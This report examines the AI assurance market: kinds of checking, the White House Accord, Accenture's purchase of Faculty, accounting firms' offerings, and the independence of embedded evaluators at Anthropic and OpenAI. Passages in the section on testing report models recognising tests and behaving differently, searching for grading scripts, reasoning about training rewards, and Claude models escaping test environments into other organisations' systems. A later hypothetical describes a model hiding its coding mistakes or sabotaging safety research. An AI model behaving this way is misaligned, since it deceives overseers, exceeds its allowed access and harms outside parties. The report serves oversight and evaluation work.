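# Consolidation in AI assurance: accounting and consulting firms as evaluators of frontier models

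## What is AI assurance, and why are developers buying it now?

AI assurance means checking an AI system, or the company that builds it, against stated criteria and reporting the result to people who will rely on it. The checker is usually a paid outsider. Much of this work concerns ordinary business software. A newer and smaller part concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) and the developers that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

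A few specialist organisations developed the evaluation of frontier models. METR and Apollo Research, for example, test models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Larger firms have since entered the market. The big accounting networks sell AI reviews alongside their audits of company accounts, and the consultancy Accenture has bought the British AI company Faculty. In September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that each would bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. This made it urgent to know whether large firms will absorb the specialists and, if they do, whether anyone could trust the findings.

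### Five kinds of checking

"Evaluated", "audited" and "certified" describe different work, though they sound alike in a press release. Suppose a developer called Brackley Labs is about to release a model called Wren. In its published safety policy, Brackley promises to test every model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, and to hold back any that scores above a set threshold.

A model evaluation measures a model's performance by scoring its answers to a fixed set of tasks. Suppose an outside laboratory asks a model called Wren 400 virology questions, and Wren gets 38 per cent right against a threshold of 50 per cent. The score shows how that version of Wren did on those questions with that style of prompting. It doesn't establish whether a more skilful user could get better answers, or whether 50 per cent was a sensible threshold.

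In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and look for any way to make the model misbehave. Suppose a dozen biologists and programmers spend two weeks testing Wren and find three ways around its refusals, and Brackley then fixes all three. Readers would know that determined people could get around the refusals and that Brackley fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but not how many remain, because the testers can't count the ones they missed.

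In an audit, the auditors examine the company's conduct by reading test logs, interviewing staff and comparing what Brackley did with what it promised in its policy. They might discover that the company ran the virology test on an early version of Wren and never repeated it after further training, which no one could tell from the score alone. But auditors of this kind don't assess whether the policy itself is adequate, so they could find that a company fully complied with a weak policy.

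Attestation is narrower. It means that an accountant gives a formal conclusion on a claim someone else has made. Brackley's managers might claim that between January and June only listed employees could copy Wren's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The accountant samples the access records and reports whether the claim holds. The accountant does not examine biological weapons risks unless the managers make a claim about them. Accountants have begun to extend attestation to cover AI more broadly. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier CPAs as AI system evaluators*, EY has been working on attestation services that follow an AI system from development through operation to retirement.

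In certification, a certifier checks a product or a company's management practices against a published standard and issues a certificate. ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers matters such as who in a company is responsible for AI risk and how the company reviews its systems, so Brackley could hold this certificate before Wren existed. According to the American accounting firm Sensiba, ANAB, a US body that vets certifiers, first accredited a certifier for the standard in September 2024. Other certificates relate more directly to the product. In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for audit and advisory firms, announced that it had passed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that covers data protection, operating limits, resistance to attack and prevention of errors. That certificate is useful to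 an accounting firm that gives client files to Fieldguide's agents, but it provides very little evidence about whether the underlying model might deceive its own developer.

### Who checks, who pays and who relies on the result

An assurance engagement has three parties: the company being examined, the checker, and the reader who relies on the report without having seen the evidence. The accounting profession's standard assurance product for technology companies is the SOC (System and Organization Controls) report. For example, a payroll processor holds data on its clients' employees. An accountant examines the processor's controls over that data, and the clients read the report instead of each sending their own inspectors. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* explains that the accountant reaches a conclusion on whether the controls are suitably designed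 and operate effectively.

A company normally chooses and pays the firm that examines it. This is practical because the company holds the evidence, and the readers are too numerous and scattered to hire an examiner together. But it also gives the examiner a reason to please the company. Grants give some evaluators of frontier models another source of money, though not necessarily one with fewer conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such evaluators, remain tied to the industry through wealthy donors, those donors' foundations, and staff who move between the evaluators and the industry.

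Readers also need to know how thorough the check was. Accountants have terms for this that AI evaluators mostly lack: reasonable assurance and, for a lighter check, limited assurance. To give reasonable assurance on Brackley's claim about the weights, an accountant might test sixty of nine hundred access permissions, try to copy the weights from an unlisted account, and search for other routes to the same files. The accountant would then give an opinion, though not a guarantee, that the claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant might interview the security team, read the policy and scan the monthly totals for oddities. The accountant would then report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. American accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review.

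Reports on frontier models rarely carry either label, so a statement that evaluators "found no dangerous capability" could be based on an afternoon of questions or on months of work inside the company. Some outside reviewers have had no access before a release, others less than a week, and others more than twenty working days.

### The firms that sell it

What a firm can sign depends on how it is organized. The Big Four (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) are professional-services networks. Each consists of legally separate firms, generally one or more per country, that share a brand, working methods and a coordinating body that does not serve clients. Partners own the member firms. "EY" on an American audit report refers to Ernst & Young LLP, a US partnership, and EY's German member firm is not ordinarily responsible for that work.

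Member firms sell audit, tax and consulting under a shared brand, and these businesses are closely linked. Five weeks after the White House agreement, EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance to company directors. EY filed the page under assurance, and a partner in risk consulting co-wrote it. This is not improper. A firm with both practices can advise a board on its AI controls or check those controls for outsiders, but if it does both for the same company, it reviews its own advice.

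Unlike the Big Four, Accenture is a single listed company with outside shareholders. It sells consulting, technology and outsourcing, and does not audit company accounts. In the United States, only licensed accounting firms can issue attestation reports under the profession's standards, and this work is subject to the profession's rules on independence and quality review. A consultancy's duties come mainly from its contract with the client. Schellman, which describes itself as a top-50 accounting firm focused on IT compliance and cybersecurity, can sign a SOC report even though it is far smaller than Accenture, which cannot. Big Four firms also sell consulting, and when one of their consulting teams red-teams a model, that work is not an attestation.

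### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Most outside testing happens late, when the developer has finished or nearly finished a model and gives an evaluator brief access. In embedded evaluation, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, so they can follow training, read internal results and see how the company uses unreleased models.

Part of the argument for embedding is that models increasingly recognise tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) explains that any evaluation assumes behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in use. The paper reproduces an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly recognised that it was being tested and decided against misbehaving. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo Research's chief executive, Hobbhahn, reported that the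 rate of such awareness rose from 1 to 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. Some models searched for the file containing the grading script.

More worryingly, Hobbhahn's talk described experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. A clean score may therefore partly reflect the model's ability to recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. Apollo would benefit from such access, so its recommendation should be read with some care, but it is hard to see how an evaluator with only a chat window could tell whether a model was behaving well just because it was being tested.

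Timing also matters, because harm can occur before there is a finished product to test. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own. The harm in these cases came from the developers' testing, so an evaluator would have needed to examine the test set-up and the people running it, neither of which can be seen from a copy of the model received at release.

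Evaluators who see only the final model can also miss what happened during training. Hobbhahn describes models that reason about how the training process will reward them. An evaluator can look for this reasoning directly in the training records, but without them has to guess at it by questioning the final model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore favours testing at intervals across a model's whole life. It suggests testing when, for example, a model in training overtakes the best existing one on general benchmarks, a released model gains new tools, or outside advances let users get more from a model already on the market.

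Developers can object that outsiders with this much access could leak training methods to competitors or attackers. Apollo Research answers that secrecy is a reason to use a third party, who can examine sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but argues that detecting scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) takes unusual expertise, which one outside organisation can build up and share across several developers. That works only if such assessments become normal practice rather than a one-off arrangement with a single willing company.

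The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside evaluators bring independent methods and a fresh perspective, but holds that they complement internal safety work and cannot replace it. With their present access, they could hardly replace it anyway. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, finds that METR, Apollo and even the US government's testing centre, CAISI, lack the time and model access for rigorous tests.

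Embedding the evaluator would ease that shortage but make it depend daily on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has made this a practical concern. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's general approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The document runs to two pages, one of them signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, in which each company undertakes to:

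1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems;
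3. partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended;
4. designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the work, receive reports from the control teams and from the internal and external checkers, and see that the company fixes what they find.

The design comes from corporate finance, where a listed company has internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee. Under the third commitment, the outside party tests controls, which is accounting firms' usual work, though the phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets each company hire a laboratory that probes models instead. The task is smaller than a SOC examination, in which the accountant considers whether the controls are suitably designed as well as whether they operate. The Accord mentions only operation, so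 a developer could get a good report even if its controls were designed to catch the wrong things.

The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part in its place. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the terms. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The board committee should meet by the same date to review compliance, although according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only aim to hold that meeting.

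As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The sequence is also awkward, because auditors need criteria to check against but are due a month before the standards. Each company will set its own standards, and some auditors may help write the ones they later test. If all six companies keep to their own standards, the audit reports will be hard to compare.

The arrangement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. For buyers and sellers of assurance, the missing definitions matter more. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article by the head of that firm, notes that the text does not define who is qualified to do the assessments,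 what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but Desai is right about the omission. It leaves each developer to decide for itself what counts as an independent auditor, so two developers could keep the same promise with checks of vastly different rigour.

### Law, customers and insurers

Legislation also encourages developers to buy assurance, though some laws do so more strongly than others. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives those developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such models, unless a model is no riskier than one already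 assessed or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. Unlike the Accord, the code covers the model as well as the controls around it, and it at least mentions evaluators' qualifications.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports. The effects of these laws depend heavily on how officials apply them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond its borders. At the federal level, Newsday (2026) reported an executive order that lets the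 government vet advanced models for national-security risks for up to a month before release, though developers may decline to take part.

Lawsuits and investors may give developers more reason to buy assurance than statutes do. Duball notes that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus, and that OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A developer facing such legal risks has reason to want an outsider's record showing that it took care. But that record can hurt the developer in court if it lists problems the developer knew about and didn't fix, so companies have a motive to keep the scope of an engagement narrow.

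Business customers mostly want assurance in a form their purchasing departments already know how to read. According to Desai, they need to know who did the assessment, whether those people had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Accounting firms are adapting familiar products to meet the demand. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes firms that already sell risk assessments and tests of whether an AI system meets set performance criteria, and KPMG is preparing clients for a revision of the criteria behind SOC reports that will cover AI. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, has gone further and paired its SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, which Desai says includes fresh technical tests every quarter. Quarterly testing makes sense for products that change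 so quickly, but it is less certain that anyone's methods can keep pace with frontier models. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the systems are evolving faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

Insurers have a more direct interest in the results, because they pay when a system fails. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind AIUC-1, combines certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. An insurer that knows how an agent performed under attack can in principle use that to set the premium. So far this applies to agents that businesses deploy. A frontier developer's potential losses are much larger, and there is little sign yet that insurers require outside evaluation before covering them.

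## Who is buying AI evaluation firms, and are accounting firms among them?

Accenture's purchase of Faculty, which closed in March 2026, is the clearest case of a large firm buying an evaluator of frontier models. Accenture is a consultancy and doesn't audit company accounts, so the deal is poor evidence that accounting firms are taking over evaluation. Accounting firms have mostly built their own AI assurance practices or partnered with specialists, and they sell largely to businesses that use AI. Several of the best-known evaluators of frontier models still have no corporate parent.

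### Accenture's purchase of Faculty

Physics researchers Marc Warner and Angie Ma founded Faculty in London in 2014 with Andrew Brookes, a software engineer. According to Consultancy.uk's *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026), the company was previously called Advanced Skills Initiative and runs a fellowship that helps science graduates and postdoctoral researchers move into industry.

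By the time of the sale, Faculty's services included AI strategy, AI safety, and designing and building AI systems (Accenture, 2026). During the COVID-19 pandemic, it built an Early Warning System for Britain's National Health Service. It also sells Frontier, a product that links a company's data, AI models and business processes to help managers make decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) compares Faculty with Palantir, an American company that builds data-analysis software for governments and businesses.

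Faculty had also tested frontier models. In an advertisement for a technical director of AI safety, it named OpenAI and Anthropic as clients for red-teaming and technical testing. It also said that it had helped set up the UK's AI Security Institute, and that its technical work had helped bring about the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Companies have reason to present themselves favourably when recruiting, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has vouched for part of this account. In an endorsement on Faculty's website, he describes it as one of the teams OpenAI trusts to help show that its models will meet "the safety standards that we set out", which suggests that Faculty was checking the models against OpenAI's own standards.

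Accenture announced its purchase of Faculty, which tests AI models, on 6 January 2026 and completed it on 16 March. More than 400 Faculty employees moved to Accenture. Faculty's head, Warner, became chief technology officer for the whole of Accenture and joined its global management committee, so he now helps to run a company that sells AI projects.

Accenture didn't disclose the price it paid for Faculty. Consultancy.uk cites a Financial Times report in which two of Faculty's investors, Apax Digital and Mercuri, said the deal had made it a "unicorn", a start-up worth more than $1 billion (about £740 million). A Mercuri partner made the same claim on LinkedIn, according to BusinessCloud. Investors like to advertise a successful sale, so their claim is weaker evidence than a figure from Accenture would be. In its quarterly report, Accenture (2026) gives only a total of $2.8 billion for all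 the acquisitions it completed in the nine months to 31 May, and describes each one as immaterial on its own. At $1 billion, Faculty would account for more than a third of that total.

If the investors are right, Accenture paid £740 million for Faculty, nearly 18 times Faculty's annual revenue. That revenue was £41.7 million in the year to March 2025, up 29 per cent, and Faculty made a pre-tax loss of £3.8 million.

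Accenture probably didn't pay so much mainly for the testing work. HFS Research (2026) sees the purchase as one of several that fill gaps in what Accenture can offer companies adopting AI, with Faculty supplying "intelligence and talent" and another acquisition, DLB Associates, supplying infrastructure expertise. Accenture's announcement is mostly about helping clients rebuild their operations, and its main example is a project to improve clinical trial planning at the drug company Novartis.

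Evaluation has become a more prominent part of Faculty's work since the sale to Accenture. In a job advertisement, Faculty promised investment to take its safety work to "global scale", and in September 2026 Anthropic chose it to lead its embedded evaluation. Whether or not Accenture intended this in January, by the autumn it owned one of the most important evaluators of frontier models.

### What happens when a developer is the buyer

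A developer can also try to buy an evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a firm specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. It is unclear from this second-hand account whether OpenAI ever made a formal offer. On 16 November 2026, however, OpenAI signed an agreement for Goodfire's researchers to work inside OpenAI and analyse its models.

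Who buys an evaluator affects who can use it afterwards. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Goodfire's staff would have joined OpenAI's internal safety work, and Anthropic or Google would have had good reason to keep unreleased models away from them. Under Accenture, Faculty can still work for several competing developers. A cybersecurity vendor could instead turn an evaluator's tests into software that protects its customers' AI systems. That might make those systems safer, but it wouldn't give outsiders a report on a developer's model.

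### How accounting firms entered the market

The Big Four have been adding AI assurance to the services they already sell. KPMG announced its offering in September 2025. According to *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025), it monitors how AI agents behave as well as checking that systems function. In April 2026, EY introduced services that cover a company's AI governance, risk management and controls, for audit clients and others (EY, 2026). PwC was already doing such work by July 2025, according to CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025). That announcement promoted a joint paper by the Canadian and American accounting bodies, which have an interest in their members winning the business.

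In August 2026 Deloitte expanded a practice that combines advice with assurance (Deloitte, 2026). The practice helps companies set rules for their use of AI, redesign their controls and validate their models. It also offers reports and certifications that companies can show to others. Deloitte calls this "end-to-end support", which is convenient for clients but could leave Deloitte reviewing its own advice.

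Smaller accounting firms have moved in the same direction. Aprio, an American firm, won accreditation in July 2026 to certify organisations against the international standard for AI governance (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). Grant Thornton is a less certain example. Its enterprise assurance practice covers risk, technology, sustainability and trust, so AI may be only a small part of it (O'Bannon, 2026, *Grant Thornton Launches Enterprise Assurance Services Practice*).

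These services are easy to confuse with the accounting firms' own use of AI, because the firms often announce both together. EY's April announcement is mainly about AI agents that help its staff audit company accounts. The 130,000 staff and 160,000 audits in the announcement belong to that project, so they don't measure how many clients have asked EY to check an AI system. Grant Thornton has a comparable platform, gtap, which automates routine parts of an audit. The firm is using it on private companies first and plans to extend it to listed ones. A firm could be very good at auditing with AI without knowing how to test a frontier model for deception.

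KPMG's best-known AI certificate is for one of its own tools, so it isn't evidence that KPMG can evaluate other companies' AI. In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first Big Four firm to gain certification under AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and collects their expertise for use in client work. The tool went through more than 900 tests, some of which tried to make it state falsehoods or obey instructions planted by an attacker. The certificate is some evidence that KPMG takes care with its own software, though a KPMG executive quoted by CFO Dive cautioned that it "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

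### AIUC-1 and the accountants' partnership

The AIUC-1 standard has nonetheless given accounting firms a way into technical testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose founders include people from Anthropic, developed it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. KPMG is joining a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders that helps shape the standard.

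AIUC decides which firms may audit against its standard, and accounting firms were among the first to qualify. Schellman was the first accredited auditor. Sensiba has provisional accreditation, which becomes full once it completes an audit under observation. No outside body has to approve AIUC's choice of auditors, whereas separate accreditation bodies vet the certifiers for ISO 42001. AIUC also writes the standard and sells insurance to companies that use AI agents. As an insurer it has a reason to want strict tests, but it also gains from having more companies certified.

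The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) announced its pairing of SOC 2 with AIUC-1 in October 2026. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call their product the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

The two checks work well together because each can find problems the other misses. Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. In the SOC 2 examination, an accountant might check who can change the agent's settings and whether the retailer reviews its refund records. Both could be in order even if the agent gives improper refunds to customers who make up a sympathetic story. In the AIUC-1 tests, specialists would pose as customers and try to talk the agent into such refunds. They might succeed only twice in 500 attempts. The retailer could then decide whether to lower the amount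 the agent can refund without a person's approval.

Desai, whose firm sells both kinds of work, argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators and people experienced in examining controls, because neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The partnership is a sensible way to address that problem for business software, but it does much less for frontier models. Testing whether an agent can resist a dishonest customer provides little evidence about whether a model in training is learning to hide its aims from the developer.

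The table shows the accounting and consulting firms' moves alongside the reported approach to Goodfire. It doesn't cover cybersecurity vendors or testing and certification groups, so it doesn't list every sale of an AI-testing company.

| Date | Organisation | Type | What it did | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | KPMG | Big Four accounting network | Added AI assurance to its own services | No purchase |
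| January to March 2026 | Accenture | Consultancy | Bought Faculty, which builds AI systems and tests frontier models | Undisclosed; more than $1 billion according to two investors |
| April 2026 | EY | Big Four accounting network | Launched AI assurance services | No purchase |
| July 2026 | Aprio | Accounting firm | Gained accreditation to certify AI governance | No purchase |
| August 2026 | Deloitte | Big Four accounting network | Expanded its AI advisory and assurance practice | No purchase |
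| September 2026 | Grant Thornton | Accounting firm | Launched an assurance practice that includes technology | No purchase |
| October 2026 | AICPA | Professional body | Combined SOC 2 with AIUC-1 in a partnership with AIUC | No purchase |
| Reported November 2026 | OpenAI | Developer | Considered buying Goodfire, which turned it down | More than $5 billion under consideration |

### Why evaluators sell

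The most obvious reason for a small evaluator to sell is that its income is unstable. Suppose an evaluator has fifteen staff and earns half its income from each of two developers. If one developer postpones a model by three months, the evaluator loses half its income for the quarter but still has to pay everyone. A large owner can cover the shortfall.

A large owner can also pay for growth. Faculty had raised a little over £40 million from investors since it was founded. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's share averages at least $200 million a year, more than three times what Faculty earned in total in the year to March 2025. Faculty probably could not have planned to spend that much alone.

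Selling to a larger firm can also bring access to customers. Accenture has about 784,000 employees and long-standing relationships with large companies, whereas Faculty had to win its clients one at a time. Warner explained the sale by arguing that companies need both technical expertise and the ability to make large-scale changes.

Pay is probably another pressure on small evaluators to sell. Developers want to hire the people who can find hidden flaws in frontier models, and can offer them valuable shares, while a small evaluator's shares may turn out to be worthless. Accenture can pay staff in shares that they can sell on the stock market, and the acquisition itself lets founders and early employees sell their holdings. Investors also want a chance to sell, since a high valuation doesn't guarantee later profit. Consultancy.uk found that only a third of the leading European unicorns of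 2015 were profitable a decade later.

Goodfire's reported refusal suggests that these pressures have less effect on companies with good prospects. They also affect nonprofits such as METR and Transluce differently, because nonprofits have no shareholders waiting for a sale. A nonprofit can still run short of money or lose its researchers to a richer employer, so a large firm could acquire much of its expertise by hiring its staff.

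### Why accounting firms build instead

Accounting networks already have the customers that start-ups lack. Deloitte serves nearly 90 per cent of the Fortune 500 and can offer these clients an AI review through partners they already know. Most of them want to know whether their own AI systems are under control, and any large accounting firm is used to interviewing managers, sampling records and testing controls. Buying a laboratory that studies deception in frontier models would add little to that service.

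Independence rules complicate some purchases by accounting firms. An auditor may not provide certain services, such as designing financial information systems, to a company whose accounts it audits. If a Big Four network bought a company like Faculty, which both builds and tests AI systems, it would have to check Faculty's clients against its own audit clients, and might have to end some of Faculty's contracts or give up some audits. Accenture has no audit clients, which may help explain why a consultancy bought Faculty and an accounting network didn't.

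The networks' structure also makes large acquisitions harder. Each member firm belongs to its own partners, so a billion-dollar acquisition would probably require either the partners in one country to pay for it or several member firms to agree on how to split the cost. Accenture, as a single listed company, could treat a purchase of that size as routine.

These obstacles are smaller for a cheap target. An accounting firm could buy a ten-person testing company without disrupting many of its audits, and it would gain skills that its own staff would be slow to learn. If frontier developers start giving large contracts to accounting firms, such purchases will become more attractive.

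### Are accounting giants absorbing evaluation start-ups?

On present evidence, accounting firms are not buying AI evaluation firms. The buyer in the main example, the purchase of Faculty, is not an accounting firm, and Faculty was not a typical evaluation start-up. It was eleven years old and had about 400 employees, many of whom built AI systems for clients. The deal does show that a large professional firm will buy a company with experience testing frontier models, and that a leading developer will then hire that firm for some of its most sensitive evaluation work.

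The Big Four's announcements describe practices the firms built themselves, but this doesn't rule out acquisitions of evaluators. Partnerships disclose less about their finances than listed companies do, and even Accenture, which is listed, doesn't name Faculty in its accounts. A small acquisition could easily get little attention, but buying one of the leading frontier evaluators would be hard to hide because developers and researchers follow them closely.

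OpenAI's choices are also evidence against accounting firms taking over AI evaluation. On 16 November it signed agreements with four specialists to examine its models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, none of which is an accounting firm or belongs to one. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. It may still hire an accounting firm to test its controls before the 31 December deadline.

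Those four organisations remain separately owned, although all of them now depend on OpenAI for access to the models they are assessing. Companies cannot buy government evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. These collaborations are voluntary, however, so either developer could end them.

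## Are the evaluators now working inside AI developers independent?

None of the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI is fully independent of them. Accenture has the most obvious conflict, because it sells services built on the models that Anthropic pays it to evaluate. METR and Transluce have worked for developers without a fee, but the developers still control what the evaluators see and can remove evidence from their reports. METR's access to Anthropic is the best any specialist has obtained so far. Even so, a report METR published in November 2026 omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

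### What Anthropic and Accenture agreed

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty, which Accenture had bought earlier that year, leads the work. Its staff will red-team Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test the safeguards against misuse. They will have access comparable to an employee's and be able to question the people who build and release the models. Anthropic expects them to check whether it is keeping its safety commitments, find problems its own staff have missed, and report incidents.

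Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) says that each company has committed to invest at least $1 billion, but Anthropic says only that both expect to. The money is meant to build "capacity", which could include recruitment and computing as well as fees. Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in after-hours trading, apparently because investors saw the work as good business. That gives Accenture's managers a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

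Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, so Accenture has to satisfy the company it is evaluating. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but said that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). With pooled funding, several developers would pay into a common fund that hired the evaluators, so no single developer could stop paying an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

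Losing Anthropic's money would matter much more to Faculty than to Accenture as a whole. If just a third of Anthropic's planned investment reached Faculty as fees, Anthropic would pay Faculty more each year than all of Faculty's clients combined did in the year to March 2025. The evaluators might lose their jobs if the contract ended, even though Accenture could afford the loss.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

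The two companies were already partners. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The companies also launched a joint offering for chief information officers. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is now the largest user of Claude Code.

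Accenture therefore buys Claude, earns money by helping other companies use it, and evaluates it. Suppose Faculty finds in March that a new Claude model sometimes hides its mistakes when it writes software, and Accenture's consultants have promised a bank that they will install the model in April. Whether the fault is serious enough to delay the release is a matter of judgement. Faculty's staff would know how a delay would affect their colleagues, and they could defend calling the fault either "occasional" or "serious". The bank's contract could influence their choice without anyone ordering them to tone down the report, and readers would have no way of knowing whether it had.

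Anthropic has since said, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. It is debatable whether Accenture meets this standard. Accenture has plenty of other revenue, and it announced a similar deal with OpenAI the week before its Anthropic partnership, so it could move its programmers to another tool. But moving tens of thousands of them would be slow and expensive, and much of their Claude training would be wasted. Anthropic nonetheless lists Accenture among its evaluators in the same update.

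### The case for using Accenture

Anthropic's main defence is that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. A research laboratory might test whether an agent leaks customers' data when an attacker asks for it. Someone who has installed an agent at an insurance company might know that staff approve hundreds of its requests a day without reading them, and could test what happens when one of those requests is dangerous.

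Accenture can also supply people. METR has six staff inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. Teams that small can take on only a few questions. Accenture can recruit and train many more evaluators, though it will compete with the developers for people who understand frontier models well.

Accenture also has reasons to want accurate results. Its programmers rely on Claude Code, and its clients may blame it if Claude damages their business. But these reasons apply most strongly to faults that would show up in ordinary commercial use. A model that quietly sabotaged safety research inside Anthropic might cause Accenture's clients no trouble for a long time, so Accenture would have less reason to press Anthropic about it.

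A large firm can survive losing a client, which should also make it easier to deliver bad news. But a dispute over a report could damage Accenture's sales partnership with Anthropic as well as lose it the evaluation contract. Outsiders therefore have less reason to rely on Accenture's conclusions, though Anthropic has good reasons to want its advice. Accenture could design tests based on its knowledge of business use and let an evaluator without a Claude practice judge the results.

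### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

In its October update, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that they have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

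METR had much less access six weeks earlier. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten working days, and could run a few tests of its own. It did the evaluation under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final version.

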